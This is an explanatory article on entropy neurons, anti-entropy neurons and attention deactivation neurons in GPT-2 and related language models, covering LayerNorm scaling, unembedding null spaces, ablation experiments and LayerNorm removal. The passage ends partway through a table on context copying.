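# Entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons in language models

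## The GPT-2 study and the parts of a transformer it examined

Entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons are found in transformer language models, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and similar systems. Many of the neurons that researchers can interpret respond to a particular word, grammatical form or topic in the text. These two kinds instead act on the model's internal workings. An entropy neuron makes the model's prediction of the next word more or less certain, with little effect on which word ranks first. An attention deactivation neuron weakens an attention head, one of the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

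*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes both entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons, which the researchers found while searching for neurons that recur from one training run to the next. They studied small models based on the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. Their claims concern specific parts of that design, so this section explains those parts first.

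### The residual stream and its neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. The model first turns each token and its position into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium. That vector is the start of the residual stream at that position.

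Every later component takes the stream as input, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the stream a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Because it is a sum, a researcher can subtract any one contribution.

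GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 Medium has 24. Each layer adds the output of its attention heads and then the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). The MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the normalized residual stream, the W's are learned matrices, the b's are learned constants and σ is a function that acts on each number separately. GPT-2 uses one named GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. The hidden layer between the two matrices has 4,096 units in GPT-2 Medium, and each unit is a neuron.

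A neuron has two sets of weights. Its input weights are a vector of the same length as the residual stream. The model takes the dot product of this vector with the stream, adds a constant, and applies GELU to get the neuron's activation. The output weights are a second vector of the same length, which the neuron multiplies by its activation and adds to the stream. Because the output weights are fixed after training, each neuron can push the stream along only one line, and the text determines how far. Researchers write a neuron as layer.index, counting from zero, so 23.945 is neuron 945 in the last of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers.

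Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the usual reason for studying single neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. Since σ acts on each neuron separately, the individual neurons form a privileged basis, a set of directions more likely than others to be meaningful on their own. The residual stream has no such basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

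### Attention heads and the first token

An MLP works on one position at a time. Attention heads, of which GPT-2 Medium has 16 per layer, move information between positions. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position d, the head takes the dot product of d's query with the key at d and at each earlier position s, divides by a constant, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights A_ds that sum to one. The output is then

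o_d = W_O Σ_s A_ds v_s

a weighted average of the values v_s, passed through an output matrix W_O. Queries and keys decide where information comes from. Values and the output matrix decide what arrives.

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when the head has nothing useful to fetch, as happens in most text for a head that specializes in continuing repeated phrases. In trained models, much of the surplus weight goes to the first position, which normally holds a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token with no meaning of its own. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called this pattern an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They also trained two models of 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. That model concentrated its attention on the sink token across layers and heads.

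The first position suits the role because tokens in GPT-style models cannot attend to later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first, which never takes in information from any other token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) includes measurements by Qiu and colleagues, who found that a 15-billion-parameter model sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average, and 83% in one layer.

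Even strong attention to a sink can add almost nothing to a head's output, because some sink tokens have value outputs that stay near zero, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). The survey also reports a test of the sum-to-one explanation. Adding one to the softmax denominator, which lets a head's weights total less than one, cut first-token attention from 65% to 3.3%. Neuron 4.3594, the main example of an attention deactivation neuron, works by raising one head's attention to BOS.

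### From the residual stream to a probability

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a prediction in three steps, which Gurnee and colleagues write as

p(y|x) = Softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

LayerNorm comes first. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation:

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. The denominator is the LayerNorm scale. Whatever the length of the incoming vector, the outgoing one has nearly the same length every time. (Full implementations also multiply by learned gains and add learned constants, which interpretability researchers usually fold into the next matrix. Some newer models, Llama 2 among them, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.)

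The unembedding matrix W_U comes next. It holds one vector per vocabulary token, and the dot product of that vector with the normalized stream is the token's logit, or raw score. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. Adding 5 to all 50,257 logits does not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

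Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the resulting distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, with an entropy of 0.83 (using natural logarithms). Halving the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 51%, 31% and 19% and raises the entropy to 1.02. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the prediction is less confident. A larger LayerNorm scale shrinks the logits in this way. Entropy neuron 23.945 strongly affects the scale but has hardly any direct effect on the logits.

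### What weight norms and ablations can reveal

A model has tens of thousands of neurons, so researchers need a way to choose which to study. One way is to look for neurons whose weight vectors have a large length, or norm. Weight decay, a standard part of training, pulls every weight towards zero. In effect it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so doubling a neuron's norm quadruples its penalty. A large norm therefore survives training only if it lowers the model's prediction error by enough to offset the penalty. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, use the same reasoning to infer that a neuron with a large norm and almost no direct effect on the logits probably matters in some other way. The norm doesn't show what that way is. Most of the largest-norm neurons that Gurnee and colleagues checked just responded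 to the BOS token.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers intervene on it. The commonest intervention is ablation: replace the neuron's activation with an uninformative value, run the rest of the model, and compare the outputs. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average n̄ over many tokens, which for a last-layer neuron changes the final residual stream from x to

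x + (n̄ − n) w_out

where n is the actual activation and w_out the output weights. This keeps the neuron's constant contribution and removes only its variation. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zero ablation can push a network into states it never reaches on real text, in which case the damage says little about the neuron's normal job. Path ablation is narrower. It deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of one chosen component, such as a single attention head, and leaves it in place everywhere else.

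A neuron may have a function even if ablating it has little effect. In the June 2024 version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues caution that single-neuron ablations can mislead when several similar neurons share a function or when two neurons consistently cancel each other out.

### The search for universal neurons

The study began with the broader question of whether different networks learn the same internal mechanisms. If they do, an explanation of one model should apply to others. Gurnee and colleagues also expected neurons that recur across models to be easier to interpret, because many neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, and two separately trained networks are very unlikely to combine the same unrelated things in one neuron.

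The study looked for recurring neurons where they were most likely to appear, in models that shared an architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) had already trained five GPT-2 Small models (124 million parameters each) and five GPT-2 Medium models (355 million each), each for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, a public corpus. The study labels them GPT2-small-a to -e and GPT2-medium-a to -e.

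These models are replications, not OpenAI's own weights, which matters for anyone checking the results. Stanford CRFM's *Download Models* lists GPT2-medium-a as Arwen. A neuron's index is arbitrary, since swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights doesn't change the model's behavior. Neuron 23.945 in Arwen therefore has no particular connection to neuron 23.945 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium or in the other four Stanford models.

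So the researchers had to match neurons by behavior. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, through the models and tracked each neuron's activation. They computed the correlation between each neuron in model a and every neuron in models b, c, d and e, and kept the best match in each model. Storing all the activations for just two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals instead.

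A best match picked from 98,304 candidates will look fairly good by luck alone. To correct for this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The rotated layer carries much the same information, but its units are now arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is the average, over the four other models m, of the difference between the two best matches:

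ϱ_i = mean over m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_rotated(i, j) ]

If a neuron's correlation with its best matches averages 0.80, and its correlation with its best matches among the rotated units averages 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. A neuron counts as universal in the study if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5.

In GPT2-medium-a, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed the test for universality. Gurnee and colleagues put the share at 1.23%, although their counts work out to 1.27%. In GPT2-small-a it was 4.16%, a gap that surprised them. They suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But the share was only 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family with the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small, so size alone can't explain the differences.

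The neurons that passed were mostly easy to interpret. They tended to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Some fired on a single word, some on the token after a comma, and some on medical text. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one neuron fired on the letter itself and, less strongly, on tokens beginning with it.

Gurnee and colleagues concede that there is no principled reason to choose 0.5 as the cutoff. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, show how much the share of neurons that pass depends on it. Three quarters of the way through the training of the Stanford GPT-2 Small models, 5.71% of neurons passed at 0.5, 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6. (This study compared models one pair at a time and used 5 million tokens, so its 5.71% does not contradict the earlier 4.16%.) In the January 2024 version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues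 took the low share as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They dropped that remark from the published version and said only that 1–5% of neurons pass a certain threshold.

Nandan and colleagues also found that setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing the remaining 95% or so changed them very little. The result is surprising if it holds up, but it has limited bearing on neurons near the output because the damage was by far the greatest in the first layer.

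### Universal activations and functional roles

Gurnee and colleagues found entropy neurons and attention deactivation neurons by examining weights rather than through this correlation work, since matching activations across seeds shows only that neurons fire on the same text, not how they affect the rest of the network. They picked out neuron 23.945 because it had a large weight norm but an exceptionally small effect on the logits, then fixed its activation at various values and observed the output. They found neuron 4.3594 by scoring how strongly each neuron's output weights should raise a head's attention to BOS, and tested it with path ablation. They do not give the excess correlation of either neuron.

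Whether a neuron's activations are "universal" therefore does not necessarily show whether its mechanism is. Another seed might produce an entropy neuron that fires on quite different text, or spread the same job over several weaker neurons. In both cases the activations would not match even though the mechanism was present. Two neurons can also fire on the same text but do different things.

The study uses the phrase "universal functional roles" for its findings from weights, but the evidence for universality is uneven. It is strongest for a third group, prediction neurons, which raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. These neurons become more common after the midpoint of the network in all five GPT-2 Medium models, and five Pythia models show largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues report examples of entropy neurons in two models, GPT2-medium-a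 and GPT2-small-a, and demonstrate attention deactivation neurons in GPT2-medium-a.

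## How entropy neurons change a model's confidence in GPT-2

Neuron 23.945 has the 15th largest weight norm in GPT2-medium-a, so weight decay penalizes it heavily, yet its effect on the logits varies less across tokens than that of any other neuron in the model. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix gives 50,257 nearly identical numbers, one per token. The neuron therefore shifts every logit by about the same amount, which barely changes the probabilities. Because it is in the last layer, no later attention head or MLP can use its output, so the final LayerNorm is the only remaining component through which it could affect the prediction.

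### Neuron 23.945 and its opposite

Gurnee and colleagues hypothesized that neuron 23.945 works through the LayerNorm scale, with an effect similar to raising the temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by a chosen number before the softmax. To test this, they fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As the activation of neuron 23.945 increased, the LayerNorm scale increased dramatically and the output entropy rose, while the rank of the correct next token stayed mostly the same. The effect on the loss (the model's prediction error) depended on whether the model was initially underconfident or overconfident.

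The 20 comparison neurons came from outside the top tenth for norm and the bottom tenth for logit variance. They show that typical neurons don't behave like neuron 23.945, but they don't show how a neuron with an equally large norm and ordinary effects on the logits would behave.

Neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier, also has a large norm, and its output weights point in nearly the opposite direction to those of 23.945, with a cosine similarity of −0.886 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Raising its activation lowered the LayerNorm scale and the average entropy, so Gurnee and colleagues call it an anti-entropy neuron. They found an even more dramatic pair in GPT2-small-a.

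Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that fixing a neuron's activation shows what the neuron can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. They also noticed cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy, and took this as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complicated.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, had already found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium. They ran the model on 100 factual prompts and looked for neurons that were always active. Each of layers 18 to 23 had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large norms, and their output weights, converted into token probabilities, gave distributions closer to uniform than usual. Katz and Belinkov guessed that such neurons might regularize the model or add a constant bias to the residual stream, but they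 did not test this with interventions. Mean ablation can test the constant-bias idea, because it would change nothing if a neuron only added a constant.

### How the LayerNorm scale sets confidence

The proposed mechanism is a matter of geometry. Take the final residual stream after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean, and split it into two perpendicular parts, r and u. The part r lies in the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. The part u lies in the effective null space, the directions that the matrix maps almost to zero, so it goes unread. By Pythagoras, the length of the whole vector is √(|r|² + |u|²). The LayerNorm scale is this length divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. Leaving out the tiny constant ε,

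logits = W_U (r + u) / scale ≈ √d · W_U r / √(|r|² + |u|²)

The unread part u now appears only in the denominator. A neuron whose output weights lie in the null space changes only u, so it multiplies every logit by the same factor.

In the toy vocabulary of three tokens, suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and u starts at zero. A neuron then adds enough output in the null space to raise |u|² from 0 to 3|r|². The denominator doubles from |r| to √(4|r|²), or 2|r|. This halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0 and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02, just as setting the temperature to 2 would.

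A larger scale always raises the entropy in this simplified picture. If b multiplies every logit z, the entropy changes at the rate

dH/db = −b · Var(z)

where the variance is weighted by the current probabilities. The right-hand side is never positive, so shrinking b can't lower the entropy.

More activation does not always mean a larger scale, though. If the neuron's activation rises by a, and w is its output weights, the squared length of the unread part becomes

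|u + a w|² = |u|² + 2a (u · w) + a² |w|²

When u already points away from w, the middle term is negative. Raising the activation a then shortens u until a reaches −(u · w)/|w|², and lengthens it after that. In the example, suppose |u|² is 3|r|² and u points directly away from w, so the logits are 1, 0.5 and 0 and the entropy is 1.02. A neuron output of length √3|r| cancels u, which restores the logits to 2, 1 and 0 and lowers the entropy to 0.83. Twice as much output makes u as long as it was at the start, but in the opposite direction, which returns the entropy to 1.02.

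The same neuron can therefore raise or lower the entropy, depending on what the residual stream already contains. The opposite effects of 23.945 and 22.2882 make sense if the stream usually has a component on 23.945's side. If it sometimes falls on the other side, perhaps because 22.2882 is strongly active, then more activation of 23.945 would lower the entropy. This could explain the exceptions that Gurnee and colleagues noticed, though they left the cause open. (The account is less complete for 22.2882 itself, since its output also passes through the attention heads and MLP of the last layer.)

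The match with temperature is only approximate, partly because the null space is only nearly null. LayerNorm also adds its learned constants after dividing by the scale, so they contribute a fixed amount to each token's logit that doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose the scaled parts of three logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the fixed parts are 0, 0.6 and 0. The totals are 2, 1.6 and 0, so the first token leads. Doubling the LayerNorm scale gives 1, 1.1 and 0, so the second token now leads. A temperature of 2 would have halved the totals to 1, 0.8 and 0 and kept the order.

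### Testing the mechanism in GPT-2 Small

The derivation holds only if the unembedding matrix has a null space, entropy neurons write to it, and their influence disappears when the LayerNorm scale is held fixed. Stolfo and colleagues checked all three conditions in GPT-2 Small.

They first needed a way to pick out the neurons. For each neuron in the last layer, they compared its output weights with the unembedding vector of every token and computed the variance of the cosine similarities:

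LogitVar(w_out) = Var over tokens t of [ (W_U,t · w_out) / (|W_U,t| |w_out|) ]

where W_U,t is the vector for token t. A neuron that promotes a few particular tokens has a high LogitVar, and one that treats all tokens alike has a low one. Dividing by the lengths keeps a large norm from inflating the score. A handful of neurons combined a very low LogitVar with a large norm, and Stolfo and colleagues selected six of them for closer study.

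Singular value decomposition can reveal the null space of the unembedding matrix. It finds a set of perpendicular directions in the residual stream and gives each one a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches that direction. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions. Sorted from largest to smallest, the singular values drop sharply near number 755 to values close to zero, so after training, the last dozen or so directions have almost no direct effect on the prediction. This is odd because the matrix maps 768 dimensions into 50,257 and could have used every direction to tell tokens apart.

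All six entropy neurons' output weights lie almost entirely in those last directions. To measure this for every neuron in the layer, Stolfo and colleagues calculated the fraction of its norm that falls within the bottom 12 directions:

ρ = |V₀ᵀ w_out| / |w_out|

where the columns of V₀ are the 12 directions. A neuron entirely inside the null space has ρ = 1. One pointing in a random direction would have a ρ of around √(12/768), or 0.125.

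Weights alone can't show that the scale carries the neuron's influence, so they also ran an ablation in two versions. In the first they set a neuron to its mean activation, let LayerNorm recompute its scale, and recorded the absolute change in loss. The average over all tokens is the neuron's total effect. In the second they made the same replacement but held the scale at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits:

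total effect = E | L(x, scale of x) − L(x′, scale of x′) |

direct effect = E | L(x, scale of x) − L(x′, scale of x) |

Here L is the loss, x is the original final residual stream, and x′ is the stream after ablation. They ran both versions on 25,600 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text, for the six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons.

For the random neurons the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Across the last layer, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest values of 1 − direct/total, the measure Stolfo and colleagues use for the share of the effect that runs through LayerNorm. They preferred it to simply measuring how much the change in scale matters, because any neuron with a large norm changes the scale, including one that mainly boosts a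 single token. (It is not a true percentage. Both effects are averages of absolute values, so a neuron whose two routes partly cancel can have a direct effect larger than its total effect.)

This is much stronger evidence than the fixed-activation experiment, because the neurons' activations came from real text and the comparison isolates the effect of the scale. It also counts against the constant-bias explanation for these six neurons, since mean ablation changed the loss.

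Direct logit attribution, a standard way of measuring how much a component contributes to a prediction, largely misses the effect of entropy neurons. The method takes the component's output, divides it by the LayerNorm scale recorded during the original run, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix. For an entropy neuron the result is close to zero, because the neuron acts by changing the LayerNorm scale, which the method holds fixed.

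The method also misestimates the effects of attention heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) subtracted each attention head's output in GPT-2 Small, recomputed the scale, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. The method's estimates had an average error equal to 49% of the average size of the true effect.

### Removing LayerNorm

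Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues later extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-parameter XL, chiefly to make models easier to interpret.

The procedure replaces the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with its average over many tokens, which makes the LayerNorm a linear operation that divides every token's vector by the same number. Replacing them all at once ruins the model, so Baroni and colleagues removed one LayerNorm at a time, leaving the final one until last, and trained the model on OpenWebText between removals. They also added a penalty for standard deviations that differed between positions. GPT-2 Medium took 500 training steps, or about 260 million tokens. As a control, they gave another copy of each model the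 same amount of ordinary fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place.

Baroni and colleagues then ranked the last-layer neurons by norm divided by LogitVar. Neurons 23.1083, 23.1108 and 23.3144 ranked highest in each of the original GPT-2 Medium, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. These models use OpenAI's weights, so 23.945 has no special role in them. They mean-ablated the three neurons on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a version of the Pile that excludes text with tokens missing from OpenWebText.

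| GPT-2 Medium | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on the filtered Pile | Effect of ablating the top three entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.815 | 2.539 | Entropy falls by over 3%, loss changes by 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.739 | 2.572 | Same pattern, but weaker |
| Without LayerNorm | 2.764 | 2.635 | No measurable change |

The last row matches the derivation. With a constant in place of the LayerNorm scale, u drops out of the formula for the logits, and a last-layer neuron has no other way to affect the output. The result is close to a mathematical necessity, provided that fine-tuning did not give the neurons a new function. Evidently it did not, since they kept their large norms and still pointed mainly into the null space, where their output could no longer affect the logits.

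Ordinary fine-tuning, the control, also weakened the entropy neurons, so removing LayerNorm does not account for all of the difference between the original and the LayerNorm-free model. Baroni and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have weakened the neurons by slightly shrinking the effective null space, but they say in a forum post about *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that they have no good explanation yet.

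The LayerNorm-free models were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 in the original to 2.53. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The July 2025 version of the paper gives the original model's error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. GPT-2 XL's error of 0.022 is consistent with this correction. Calibration error would then have less than doubled.

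The disabled entropy neurons probably explain only part of the fall in entropy. The fall is about 12%, while ablating the top three neurons in the original model lowered entropy by little more than 3%. Other entropy neurons may account for some of the rest, and so may fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning lowered entropy from 2.396 to 2.358, while the version without LayerNorm had an entropy of 2.381.

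Results from GPT-2 Small suggest that the overconfidence also has other causes. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control, its entropy dropped to about 2.785, matching that of the LayerNorm-free model. The losses still differed by about 0.06, so ablating these neurons does not reproduce every effect of removing LayerNorm. They suggest that attention heads and MLPs may handle uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size. The slides for their 2026 conference presentation still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

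The neurons also matter less in the larger GPT-2 models, possibly because the boundary of the null space is less distinct there. GPT-2 XL is an exception, but the paper's description of it is confusing. It reports that ablating the top three neurons in the original XL made the model more confident "rather than" less. However, ablation lowered entropy in GPT-2 Medium, which means that model also became more confident. Presumably entropy rose in XL instead.

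GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 higher than the control on OpenWebText and 0.06 higher on the filtered Pile. Further training did not close the gap. This suggests that LayerNorm as a whole has a real but small benefit, and the entropy neurons account for only part of it. The ablation in the original model measures their contribution more directly, and it changed the loss by only 0.1%. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the 2026 conference version, says more cautiously that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

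On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused this high average. They contained tokens, such as tabs and form feeds, that never occur in OpenWebText, and the loss on single tokens reached five million. LayerNorm prevents such extreme losses because it gives every vector nearly the same length before the unembedding, which limits the size of the logits. It therefore limits a model's confidence even without entropy neurons. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026), a later study, keeps the final normalization layer by default because it anchors the scale of the residual stream. Its method can remove that layer too, but only by adding a training penalty that keeps the scale near a fixed target.

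## What entropy neurons do on real text and in other models

Neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, is one of the strongest of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. To find out what it does on ordinary text, they capped its activation at its mean and compared the loss on each token with and without the cap.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

The cap slightly lowered the loss on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted correctly, but raised it on tokens where the model was confidently wrong. The neuron's normal activity therefore acts as a hedge against very large losses from confident errors. In one passage from C4, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", as in "Mesotherapy", but the passage continues differently. Neuron 11.2378 is active at that point and reduces the spike in loss.

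The hedge can reduce the average loss even if the model is rarely wrong, because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. Suppose one token leads the only alternative by 6 logits, so its probability is 99.8%. The loss is 0.002 if that token is correct and 6.00 if it is not. Halving the lead to 3 logits lowers the probability to 95.3%, and the losses become 0.049 and 3.05. The less confident prediction has a lower average loss if the leading token is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time.

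Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in neuron 31.3228, the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B. Opposite effects on right and wrong predictions partly cancel in an average, which may help explain why Baroni and colleagues saw so little change in average loss when they ablated entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

### Repeated text and induction heads

Language models are especially confident when a text repeats itself. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of C4 text followed immediately by a copy of the same text. The model's loss and entropy dropped sharply in the second copy, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

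When the researchers capped neuron 11.2378 at its mean activation from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. The same intervention on neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, which the geometry of the null space also allows.

The effect was smaller in natural text. In 1,000 C4 passages that each repeated a six-token phrase, capping neuron 11.2378 lowered entropy by up to 20%. Neuron 11.2870 fired strongly only in the first few tokens of a repetition, where copying is riskier. For example, if "Mr. Smith" appears early in a text, a later "Mr." may still introduce someone else.

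To test whether induction heads drive these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues forced individual heads to attend only to the BOS token, which effectively switches them off. Doing this to L5H1 (head 1 of layer 5) cut the mean activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of two other induction heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three brought the activation close to its level in the first copy. Switching off control heads from layers 5 and 6, which also attended mostly to BOS but did not perform induction, had little effect.

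The researchers then replaced L5H1's output with its average over the second copies. This removes information about which token the head is copying but keeps what its outputs have in common during repetition. Neuron 11.2378's activation fell only to about 8, so most of the head's influence seems to come from a general signal that the text is repeating.

That signal alone is not enough, because adding the same average output during the first copy did not raise the neuron's activation much. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that later components may combine it with the output of heads that detect duplicate tokens. For five of the six entropy neurons, the induction heads' direct contribution was not especially strong, and it often moved the activation in the opposite direction from the observed change. The MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and a head in layer 11 contributed more directly, so they may relay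 the signal.

*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same connection in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents supplied in its prompt. The experiments used CoQA, a set of conversational questions about given passages. In three models, mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads reduced the activation of entropy neurons, while ablating five random heads had almost no effect. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered output entropy, but ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

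On balance, though, the induction heads made the models more confident. Ablating them raised both entropy and loss on correct answers, so the entropy neurons offset only part of their effect. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that this offset makes entropy a less reliable warning of fabricated answers, because a correct answer copied from a document can still have high entropy. They did not check whether ablating the entropy neurons makes entropy a better warning, which would test the argument more directly.

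### Token frequency neurons

Entropy neurons flatten a prediction without favoring particular tokens. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which change confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. If p_i is the frequency of token i, the frequency direction has one entry per token:

v_i = log p_i − mean(log p)

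To find the neurons that work through this direction, they mean-ablated each last-layer neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the logits' component along v at its original value. Ablating a token frequency neuron has a much smaller effect in the second case. For example, raising the activation of neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, whose training corpus is public, moves the output towards the token frequencies and makes the model less confident. Surprisingly, the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model favoring common tokens, on average, even more than their frequencies justify.

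### Differences between model families

The strength of the LayerNorm mechanism varies between models. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that write mainly to the null space in every model they examined. By their measure, the LayerNorm scale accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The type of normalization does not explain the difference, because LLaMA2 and Gemma both use RMSNorm, while GPT-2 and Pythia both use LayerNorm.

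One possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Dropout encourages a network to store information redundantly, which could leave some directions of the residual stream with little effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The dropout version's unembedding matrix had generally lower singular values, with the largest difference among the ten or so smallest. Dropout therefore seems to enlarge the null space, but the comparison did not test whether it produces more or stronger entropy neurons.

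LLaMA2 7B does not fit the explanation well. Meta's published pretraining settings for it include weight decay and gradient clipping but not dropout, yet the model's entropy neurons work through normalization about as much as GPT-2 Small's do. Dropout may help create a null space without being necessary. Stolfo and colleagues leave open what causes the differences between model families.

Looking only at single neurons may also be too narrow. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examined Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the last layer, about 0.4% of the dictionary entries aligned with the null space by the study's criterion, and three quarters of those were active on more than a tenth of all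 tokens.

Removing some of these null-space directions changed output entropy far more than removing random ones. The strongest effect shrank substantially when Sun and colleagues froze the RMSNorm scale, as the mechanism predicts. Other null-space directions had almost no effect on entropy, so writing to the null space is not enough to regulate entropy. The researchers speculate that some of these other directions carry information about attention sinks instead.

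### Entropy neurons after post-training

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, often changes how confident a model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons cause this change. In the last layer of each model, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest weight norms and, from these, picked the ten with the lowest LogitVar, which measures how unevenly a neuron affects different tokens. Base and post-trained versions of the same model, including Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence.

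That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison covers only output weights, not activations. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same neurons fire more or less often. The experiments by Baroni and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken entropy neurons without replacing them.

### Do entropy neurons suppress copying from the context?

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, make the broader claim that entropy neurons suppress a model's tendency to copy from its prompt. They tested this with prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" follows the prompt, "France" relies on what the model learned in training, and some answers match neither.

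In each of five models, the researchers mean-ablated a small set of last-layer neurons with low LogitVar and a large share of their output in the null space, and compared the results with those from ablating 100 random sets of the same size. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the context's answer, with the average for the random sets in parentheses. The last column shows how the overall share of answers that changed category ranked against the shares for the random sets.

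| Model | From neither to context | From memory to context | Percentile among random sets |
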